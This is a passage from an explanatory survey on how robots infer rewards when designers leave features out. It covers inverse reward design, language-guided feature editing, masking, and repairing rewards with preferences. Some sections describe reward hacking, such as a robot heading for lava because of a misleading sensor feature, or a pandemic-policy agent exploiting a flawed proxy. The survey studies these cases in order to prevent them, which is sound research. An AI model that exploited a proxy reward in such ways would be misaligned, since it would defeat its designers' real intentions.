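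Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is unsurprising, because a robot that discounts a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about the table but still holds the cup at the wrong angle. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification or carry on with its task, depending on the setting.

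### Where the fit misleads

A missing feature can go unnoticed if it correlates with one the robot knows. In another round of demonstrations, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but began from a different position. Some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies. The researchers highlight one such path, for which the robot's confidence was low. Similarly, an owner who steers the box-pushing robot around a rug may also steer it away from a bookcase. A robot with a feature for bookcases would then attribute the correction to the bookcase and not detect that it lacks a feature for rugs.

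Giving the robot more features in advance does not remove this difficulty. With more features, more wrong reward functions can fit a single demonstration by chance, so the robot needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to rule them out.

The robot's confidence can also drop when no feature is missing. Its table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration lowers the cup at once and then moves it just above the surface. Most participants lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as noise. The robot couldn't tell from a single demonstration which of several sets of weights was right, although all 12 demonstrations together pointed to the right one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave.

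### Mapping the blind spots of a simulator

Situational confidence keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't record where the problem occurred. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build such a record for agents whose simulator left out a distinction that matters in the real world, like the car that never saw an ambulance in training. They advise against just correcting the agent's policy, because a car that learned from one ambulance to pull over would also pull over in every ordinary situation that looks the same to it. Their agent learns to predict the probability that each state it can recognise is a blind spot, and asks for help where that probability is high.

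The agent collects feedback from a person who either corrects it as it acts or demonstrates the task. Demonstrations take the person less effort but are harder to interpret. If the demonstrator changes lanes where the agent would have stayed in its lane, both actions may be acceptable, and an agent that counts every difference as an error will ask for help almost everywhere. An algorithm called expectation maximization therefore estimates how noisy the feedback is and infers the most likely label for each state from all the reports about it. A classifier then extends these labels to states the agent has not visited. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers repeat the known examples of them in the training data, then adjust the predicted probabilities to correct for the repetition.

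In two simulated games, this approach predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and the agent could use the predictions to decide when to ask for help. Corrections were informative because they concerned the agent's own actions. Demonstrations can leave some blind spots hidden, because a skilled demonstrator may never enter the situations in which the agent would fail. Sometimes, though, demonstrations alone taught the agent enough to avoid the dangerous areas.

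The agent still has no feature for ambulances, so it will need a person's help in every state it has flagged until someone extends its representation.

### Adding a feature from a spoken correction

For a long time, experts designed the features that robots used. Bobu, Wiggert, Tomlin and Dragan's *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021) is part of a line of work in which robots learn features from data instead. Recent systems use language models for much of this, because a sentence can name a feature directly, while a demonstrated path could fit many features.

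*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system of this kind called FLEX. The robot shows what it plans to do, and the person responds in ordinary language, for example "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes this correction to a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments), along with a description of the task and the robot's current features, and edits the feature set in three steps:

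- **Add.** The model judges whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
- **Generalize.** The model infers a broader intention behind the correction and widens existing features to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
- **Mask.** The model goes through the features one at a time and removes those it considers irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

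The robot then learns the weights for the edited features from demonstrations. The researchers compared FLEX with three other methods: one that only adds features, one that starts from an exhaustive list and only masks them, and one that prompts the language model once for a complete new feature set. They used seven scenarios on a small grid, in which a robot had to avoid things such as hot appliances or lava. The table gives average scores for four of the scenarios, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

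| What the feature set needed | FLEX | Adding only | Masking only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| A broader feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The removal of a feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In the next simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each task had five corrections in a row, and the objects changed along the way. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they had learned spurious features.

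Twelve people also tried FLEX alongside the add-only and mask-only methods. They watched simulated trajectories, compared them with a goal the researchers had set, and typed corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding of intent (p = 0.006) and freedom from unintended consequences (p = 0.047). Between FLEX and the mask-only method, only the difference in understanding of intent was significant (p = 0.031). When the researchers combined these typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

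The code that FLEX writes computes a feature from the robot's state, so it suits a robot that can already locate the laptop but has no reason to avoid it. If the robot's sensors or state variables don't register a rug, the language model could name the rug but not provide a way to measure it. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. An owner who likes the worn look of a dirty rug would have trouble conveying that preference.

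### Masking what an instruction leaves out

A robot with raw state data often has too many details rather than too few, and it can't tell from a few demonstrations which of them mattered. To address this, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.) Their robot's state is 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of a table, a laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

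The simplest use of the mask would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then one mistake by the language model would hide something the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

L_mask = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

The mask value m_j is 1 if the jth number in the state is relevant and 0 if it isn't, s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to that number, and r(s | ℓ) is the learned reward for s given the instruction ℓ. The average runs over the training demonstrations. The penalty grows when changing an irrelevant number affects the reward, so the robot learns to ignore such changes. The demonstrations also shape the reward, so they can partly make up for an error in the mask.

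In simulation, the researchers compared the new method with zeroing out the irrelevant numbers and with an existing method that takes the instruction as an input but uses no mask. To perform as well as the new method, the method without a mask needed on average 4.7 times as much data, and zeroing out needed up to a third more. Zeroing out did poorly when the masks came from the language model instead of the true preferences. The researchers also ran tests on a physical arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The new method's regret was 59% lower than that of the method without a mask when the masks were perfect, and 45% lower when the language model produced them.

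People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" with no object. The system then uses a language model to infer what the person was avoiding by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. This recovered the intended instruction in 76% of cases. It raised the masks' precision (the share of details marked as relevant that were relevant) from 0.53 to 0.71. Recall (the share of relevant details that the masks kept) went from 0.91 to 0.88, so clarification mainly removed irrelevant details.

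The mask treats any feature the instruction doesn't call for as one the reward should ignore. This is correct in the simulations because they are built so that the simulated person's true reward gives every irrelevant feature a weight of zero. But a real person who says "Stay away from the laptop" may well assume that the robot will also stay away from people. The masking step would then make the reward ignore distance from people, a new omission that neither the user nor the designer chose.

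### Asking about features that people neglect

Even when a robot has all the right features, a person may fail to demonstrate some of them properly. Someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, observe that the robot can't tell from this whether the person doesn't mind the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it. They model the probability of a demonstrated trajectory τ as

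P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θ_i is how much the person cares about it and β_i is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. If the person is indifferent, θ_i is zero. If the person is inattentive, β_i is zero. In both cases the term for feature i disappears, so demonstrations of this kind, however many, can't separate the two explanations.

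The robot works out which features to ask about from how much each one varies between demonstrations. People who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant, so one that varies widely may have been neglected. To decide what counts as wide, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature and record how much it varies in each case. A language model also rules out features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then picks the most probable set of neglected features and tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop. The person gives new demonstrations with that in mind. The robot uses these to learn how to handle the features it named, and uses the old demonstrations for the rest.

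In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. When one feature was neglected, it generally recovered the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features, and nearly as fast as one that knew which feature people had neglected. When two were neglected, its advantage depended on which two. Its advantage was also smaller if the first demonstrations happened to handle the neglected feature well.

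A study with 12 people and a physical arm gave a more mixed result. Participants gave extra demonstrations after no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after explanations, but got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot. However, the explanation condition was also the only one in which the robot gave extra weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the robot information about which feature the person was attending to. Participants found the conditions equally demanding, and equal numbers preferred watching the robot and receiving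 the explanation.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replace the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. They sort the features into three groups to set the robot's initial beliefs. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it seemed to learn about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of trajectories that should reveal the most about the weights when compared. Because the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in those. An explanation can also show the person which feature to look at.

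In simulation, this performed 13% better after five questions and 11% better after ten than the standard method, which starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. The explanations were less clearly useful. With one neglected feature, they helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. The robot can't learn how to balance a feature against the others from answers about that feature alone.

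With 12 human participants and ten questions per task, the corrected initial beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and together they improved it more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload. Participants found answering questions far less physically demanding than a different group had found giving demonstrations in the earlier study, although overall workload did not differ significantly. Some participants disliked having to focus on one feature and would have preferred to weigh all of them together.

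In both user studies, the researchers gave the robot the correct neglected feature, so neither study tested whether it could find that feature by itself. In the simulations, the robot had to find the neglected feature itself, and it sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected and so discarded good information.

### What a correction reveals about the reason

None of the studies described here varies the designer's reason for leaving a feature out. Bobu and colleagues removed features from the robot's hypothesis space, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used simulators that lacked a feature, and the FLEX experiments began with deliberately incorrect feature sets. In each case the robot would have done better with the missing feature, so the experiments did not test a situation in which the robot should leave the feature out.

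The two studies by Merker and colleagues come closest, because they deal with two reasons for the same pattern in the data. A demonstrator may neglect a feature out of indifference or inattention. But the robot already has the feature in both cases, and the experiments hardly test whether it can tell the two reasons apart. In the simulations, people are indifferent to the distractor objects and inattentive to some of the features that matter, but the robot relies on the language model's general knowledge to separate the two. In the user studies, the researchers told participants that all four objectives mattered, so indifference never arose. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

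A correction can help a robot infer why the designer left a feature out, but only in combination with facts the robot rarely has. Suppose half of all owners object to a dirty rug when the designer never thought of rugs. When the designer considered a washable mat and left it out, only one owner in ten objects, because the designer was usually right that it hardly mattered. If the robot initially considers the two explanations equally likely, it should favour the accidental gap by five to one after an objection. The estimate of β doesn't help the robot tell them apart, because it measures how badly the known features explain the push, and the push looks the same whether the designer forgot the rug or left it out deliberately.

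A deliberate exclusion is harder still to recognise. Owners will object to a dirty rug just as often whether the designer forgot the rug or hid it so that the robot wouldn't learn to head for it, so the robot can't use their objections to tell which happened. A system like FLEX would add a rug feature in either case. The robot could use that feature only to penalise dirt, which would do what the owner asked without defeating the designer's purpose. But it would defeat that purpose if it also started to navigate by the rug, and it couldn't have learned this from the owner's correction.

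## Inferring what the designer wanted from the reward they wrote

The reward a designer writes gives a robot some evidence about what the designer wants before anyone corrects it. An ordinary planner takes this proxy reward as a complete statement of the task and maximises it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the robot instead treat it as an observation and use it to infer the true reward, the function that would express what the designer wants. The inference takes account of the setting in which the designer worked, so it can sometimes tell whether a missing penalty carries information.

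### The reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She designs its reward with only dirt paths and lawns in mind, and it works well on them. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map that Alice considered, so the robot can't infer anything about lava from her choice and should treat both rewards as equally plausible.

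Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The conclusion depends on what else the speaker could have said. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the designer knows what the user wants and the user has to infer from the design what an object does.

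To make this exact, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists its feature totals and w gives each feature a weight. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights in the proxy and M the training environment, meaning the states, actions and transitions that the designer had in mind. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where the average runs over the trajectories that a robot would follow in M if it planned with w̃. A designer is thus more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training scores well on the true reward. As in the model of a person's pushes, β sets how closely the choice follows the score, so here it describes how good the designer is at writing rewards.

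The proxy's own weights enter this formula only through the behaviour they produce. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w for the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the robot's initial belief, and φ̃ is the average of the feature totals the proxy produces in training. The normalising term Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Z(w) is large when some other proxy would have produced behaviour that scores much higher under w. A designer whose true reward was w would probably have written that other proxy, so w loses probability.

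### Two routes and a rug

To see what this implies for an omission, suppose the training map has two routes. Route A takes 10 steps and crosses 3 rug cells, while route B takes 14 steps and crosses none. The designer could write a reward of −1 per step, or add −2 per rug cell, and chose the first. The robot initially considers these two rewards equally likely to be the true one. β is 1.

If the designer cares about the rug, route A is worth −16 to them and route B −14. The reward without a rug term sends the robot along A, and the reward with one would have sent it along B. The probability that the designer writes the reward without the term is then e^−16 / (e^−16 + e^−14), or about 0.12. If the designer doesn't care, A is worth −10 and B −14, and the probability is 0.98. With even priors, the probability that the designer cares, given that they left the term out, is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.98),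 or about 0.11.

The table repeats the calculation for other circumstances in which the designer might have written the same reward.

| Circumstances at design time | Chance of writing "−1 per step" if the designer cares | Chance if the designer doesn't care | Probability that the designer cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug was on route A, and a rug term was available | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| The map had no rug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
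| The rug was on route A, but no rug term was available | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| As in the first row, but route B took 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On a map without a rug, both rewards send the robot along A, so the designer has no reason to prefer either. If the designer had no way to mention the rug, perhaps because the robot's sensors couldn't detect it, they could only have written the reward they did. In both cases the robot's belief stays at 0.5.

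In the last row, the rug was present and the designer could have penalised it, but the detour was so long that even a designer who minded the dirt would have sent the robot across the rug (a total penalty of 16, against 20 for the detour). A penalty for the rug would not have changed the route, so its absence is no evidence of whether the designer minded. The same is true of a rug in a doorway that every route has to cross. Before treating a missing penalty as permission, a robot should confirm that the feature was present in training, that the designer could have expressed a penalty for it, and that the penalty would have changed what the robot did there.

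The strength of the evidence depends on β. In the first row, the probability that the designer cares is 0.23 at β = 0.5 and 0.02 at β = 2. The choice of planner also has a small effect. These figures assume a robot that always takes the best route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume one that follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward, which raises the 0.11 to about 0.13.

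The calculation can explain the missing term only as indifference or random error. A designer who never thought of the rug was in effect choosing without a rug term, but the formula doesn't represent what the designer had in mind. A designer may also mind the dirt but leave the rug out so that the robot won't navigate by it, and the robot would interpret this as indifference. The masks of Hwang and colleagues likewise treat whatever an instruction leaves out as a sign of indifference.

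### Approximating the normalising term

In a realistic problem the designer could have written a vast number of proxies, and computing Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a sample of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sample helped.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

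Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, with a higher β for a designer it trusts more.

The second approximation is convenient, but it loses some information that matters for omissions. It compares route A with every route the robot could have taken, including routes that no available reward would have produced. In the third row of the table, where the designer had no rug term, it would put the probability that the designer cares at about 0.11 instead of 0.5. Leaving out the normalising term would be worse, because the robot would compare only −16 with −10 and get a probability of about 0.002, no matter which rewards the designer could have written.

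### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Once the robot has a probability for each set of weights, it still has to choose a plan. Maximising the expected reward doesn't make it cautious about uncertain weights, because this is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 per cell, its average weight is zero, and the robot will cross it as though it were harmless.

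*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) reports a comparable failure in a robot that learned the value of terrain from demonstrations. A standard maximum-entropy learner gave mud a weight of zero and so ranked it above grass. Two risk-averse learners ranked mud below every other terrain because its weight was very uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning too. The robot draws a set of weights w_i from its posterior distribution (its updated probabilities) and chooses the trajectory with the best result under the least favourable of them:

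ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over w_i of w_i·φ(ξ) ].

The minimum can apply to the whole trajectory, as here, or separately to each step. Applying it to each step is more cautious, since a different w_i can be the worst case each time, and it was much more robust in the researchers' preliminary tests. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of weights. When the minimum covers the whole trajectory, a single w_i has to capture the worst case for every type of terrain.

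Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one plausible reward makes action 1 better than action 2 by 5 points, and another makes it worse by 1 point. If action 2 counts as zero, the worst case for action 1 is −1, and the robot picks action 2. If action 1 counts as zero, the worst case for action 2 is −5, and the robot picks action 1. The robot's choice changes even though the preferences are the same. The researchers compared several reference points. Setting the starting state to zero makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Using the average feature totals from training makes it fall back on familiar behaviour. This worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

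### Lavaland

The researchers tested the whole method in a grid world called Lavaland, which has four types of terrain (target, grass, dirt and lava). The true reward is for reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how often a robot using inverse reward design entered a lava cell, and compared this with a robot that simply maximised the proxy.

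In the simplest condition, the robot had an indicator feature for each terrain, including lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot could not rely on the weight in the proxy reward. Some of the plausible rewards penalised lava heavily, so the risk-averse planner avoided it.

Another condition tested reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, and the sensors always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the second sensor. The robot using inverse reward design took into account that a reward based on the other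 sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In the harder conditions, the designer had forgotten that lava might exist, and the robot had no lava indicator. It observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers turned this into a reward on the robot's observations in two ways. In one, they took 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function from the raw numbers to the reward. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and defined the reward on the classifier's output.

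With raw observations, inverse reward design worked about as well as it did with the indicators. Lava produced unusual combinations of the 50 numbers, and many of the linear rewards that explained the training behaviour gave those combinations a low value. The robot could therefore avoid lava even though no feature represented it.

All the methods did much worse with classifier features. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the three known terrains, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The inference was also harder, because the robot had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned with the classifier's labels. Inverse reward design can represent uncertainty about the value of something unfamiliar only if the robot can tell it apart from familiar things, so the same problem can affect any robot that sees the world through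 a fixed set of categories.

In all these experiments, the designer left lava out by accident. None of them included a terrain that the designer had seen in training and could have penalised but chose not to, so they do not test the evidence of indifference in the first row of the rug table.

### What the inference takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards and acknowledge that the method can't do well unless the robot's hypotheses include something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three could represent a penalty for lava.

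The robot also needs to know the training environment. A robot that arrives in a home may have no record of the rooms where its designer tested it. If it wrongly assumes that those rooms had a rug on the shortest route, it will put the probability that the owner's rug matters at 0.11 when it should still be 0.5.

Another assumption, that the designer's errors are independent, matters more when a designer writes several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one posterior distribution. Users found this easier than writing a single reward for all the environments, and it produced better behaviour, although the experiments gave users the desired trajectory, which real designers would have to work out. But suppose a designer writes "−1 per step" for three rooms like the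 one in the first row of the table. If the robot treats these as three independent decisions, the probability that the designer cares about rugs falls from 0.11 to about 0.002. If one oversight explains all three, the second and third rewards add no evidence.

Risk-averse planning has a drawback: it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot that keeps away from lava would also keep away from an unexpected pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

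Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, dispute the more basic assumption that one true reward applies to both the environment the designer imagined and the real one. In their example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mixed up which switch does which. A reward that makes the designer expect the safe outcome will make the robot press the wrong switch, and a reward that works in reality will look wrong to the designer. The example depends on attaching rewards to actions. The robot can't act once it has reached an end state, so the designer can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work however the switches were connected.

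Their alternative is to infer which states the designer expects the robot to visit or avoid. The robot finds every plan that would be optimal under the written reward in the environment as the designer pictured it. If one of these plans visits a state, the designer can't have meant to forbid it. If none does, the designer may have meant to forbid it, and if the robot can't find a plan that avoids the state, it asks. This gives a more definite answer about the rug than inverse reward design does. If the designer pictured the rug on route A and wrote "−1 per step", the robot would be certain that it may cross, because the basic method assumes that designers plan without mistakes.

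Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world in which the designer was wrong about the obstacles, doors or paths. Their robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the kind and size of grid, and met every expectation. A robot based on inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But it used a much simplified version of that method, which gave each doubtful state a fixed reward or penalty instead of computing a posterior distribution, and it couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows the value of asking.

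### When the robot is wrong about the designer's options

The third row of the rug table depends on whether the designer could have written a rug term, which the robot may not know. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their opening example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

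They classified these errors by how the options the robot assumes differ from the real ones, and by whether the best option overall was available to the person. They simulated each class in four grid worlds. The regret in the table is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. A negative number means the error helped.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
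|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets of options turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would give the same feedback with either set of options and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order.

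B3 is by far the worst class because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one simulated case, the person could demonstrate only two poor paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. All the other paths the robot considered were shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long paths and plenty of lava.

A realistic bias had a similar though milder effect. The simulated person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The one path that avoided lava altogether didn't end at the goal. The robot assumed the person had considered this path and rejected it, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

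Suppose the designer of the box-pushing robot had no way to write a rug term, but the robot assumes they did. It will put the probability that the designer cares about the rug at 0.11 when it should be 0.5. If the designer doesn't care, this is a class A2 error and moves the robot's estimate closer to the truth. If the designer does care, it is a class B2 error, and the robot has mistaken a limitation of the reward language for permission.

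Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers of such robots should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That advice works poorly for omissions from a written reward. If the robot assumes that the designer could have penalised everything, it treats every missing penalty as a decision and makes mistakes about the features that the designer cared about but couldn't express. (Their experiments used demonstrations, although they list proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with the same problem.) A robot that isn't sure what the designer could express can average over the possibilities. If it thinks the designer was equally likely to have had a rug term available or not, the probability that the designer cares about the rug is about 0.36.

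They also propose that a robot could check with the person when a choice is hard to reconcile with the options the robot assumed were available.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses an agent that books flights to show how little this can reveal about what the designer wants. The designer, again called Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight when a $7 nonstop flight would suit her better. She adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She forgets about overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one, and on its next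 booking it buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

As in the last row of the rug table, the training environment gave the designer no reason to add the penalty. More inference from the same reward can't help, so Mindermann and colleagues have the agent ask Alice to choose from a small set of rewards. In the example, neither reward counts layovers. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she chooses the reward that leads to the daytime flight, and the agent learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying the extra $2.

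Taking away the best option makes the question informative. If a perfectly rational designer picks one reward from a list of three, there are three possible answers. If the agent instead asks about pairs, it can learn the full ranking, which has six possible orders. The agent applies the same formula as before to each answer, with the small set in place of all possible proxies. The normalising term then takes little compute, and the agent knows exactly which options the designer had.

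The agent picks the question with the highest expected information, given by

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent can't predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, so that the agent doesn't ask questions Alice would answer mostly with noise.

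Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 objects for the robot to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly picked sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design, and choosing the questions carefully improved the results further. Large sets gave more information at first, but small sets eventually did better because only they required the designer to compare behaviours that weren't the best.

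Designers may find it hard to compare rewards that differ in many ways, so the researchers also tried questions in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the agent fixes the rest. These questions worked even when they used only simple weighted sums of features and the true reward depended on combinations of features. But if the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a simple weighted sum, it became confident and performed badly in new environments.

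Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that active questions still can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. In a room without a rug, for example, adding a rug term to any of the rewards on offer doesn't change the behaviour it leads to.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by letting the robot propose new environments. After the designer writes a reward, the robot looks for an environment that should reveal the most about the true reward, typically one where the current reward might fail. The designer then revises the reward to suit the new environment or writes a separate reward for it. In tests with simulated designers on a simplified driving task, where a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, this method improved behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives. He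 and Dragan also ran a study with robotics experts.

The rug example shows why this helps. The robot can propose a room where the shortest route crosses a rug and a short detour avoids it. This moves the designer from the second row of the table to the first, where leaving out the penalty would be informative. However, the robot can only propose environments it can generate. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will encounter later, so someone has to have put rugs into the simulator. If they have, and the designer then wants to penalise rugs, the method also lets the designer add new features to the reward.

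### Repairing a reward with preferences

More recent work relies less on a model of how designers write rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that inverse reward design requires a proxy that already produces nearly optimal behaviour, and the proxies in their tests do not produce it. In one test, an agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. The proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the agent keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.

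Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g to it. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates past practice. The correction then has to explain these preferences while following two further rules:

- Where the written reward already ranks two trajectories as the person does, g should stay close to zero on both.
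- Where it ranks them wrongly, g should stay close to zero on the trajectory that the person prefers. The correction then mainly lowers the reward of the other one.

The second rule reflects an assumption that when a written reward is wrong, it is usually too high. This fits omitted penalties, because leaving out a penalty never makes the written reward lower than the true one. If the owner prefers route B to route A, the robot could infer a hidden benefit of B or a hidden penalty for A, and the rule makes the robot favour the second explanation. The influence of both rules fades over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

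The researchers tested the method on pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world, with preferences simulated from the true reward. It matched or outperformed every alternative in all four environments, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and in most cases it needed far fewer comparisons. This held even in the insulin task, where the proxy penalised costly but effective treatment and so did not set rewards too high. When the researchers used an ordinary preference-learning objective without the two rules, the method performed worse and less stably.

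The method doesn't require the agent to know the training environment or the designer's options, but the agent doesn't infer anything about what the designer left out. It treats a missing penalty as correct until a comparison contradicts the written reward. The correction is then the same whether the designer forgot the political cost of lockdowns or left it out on purpose.

### Rewards written by language models

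Language models now write many reward functions, which makes the model of the designer harder to justify. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a reward written by a language model and learns a correction to it. For a simulated walking task, the language model's reward used the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that favoured standing still. A robot that applied inverse reward design to this reward would treat it as evidence that the designer didn't want it to walk. The learned correction first had to cancel part of the original reward, so learning was slower than when it started from a simple reward for staying upright. But on a set of manipulation tasks, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points the researchers tried.

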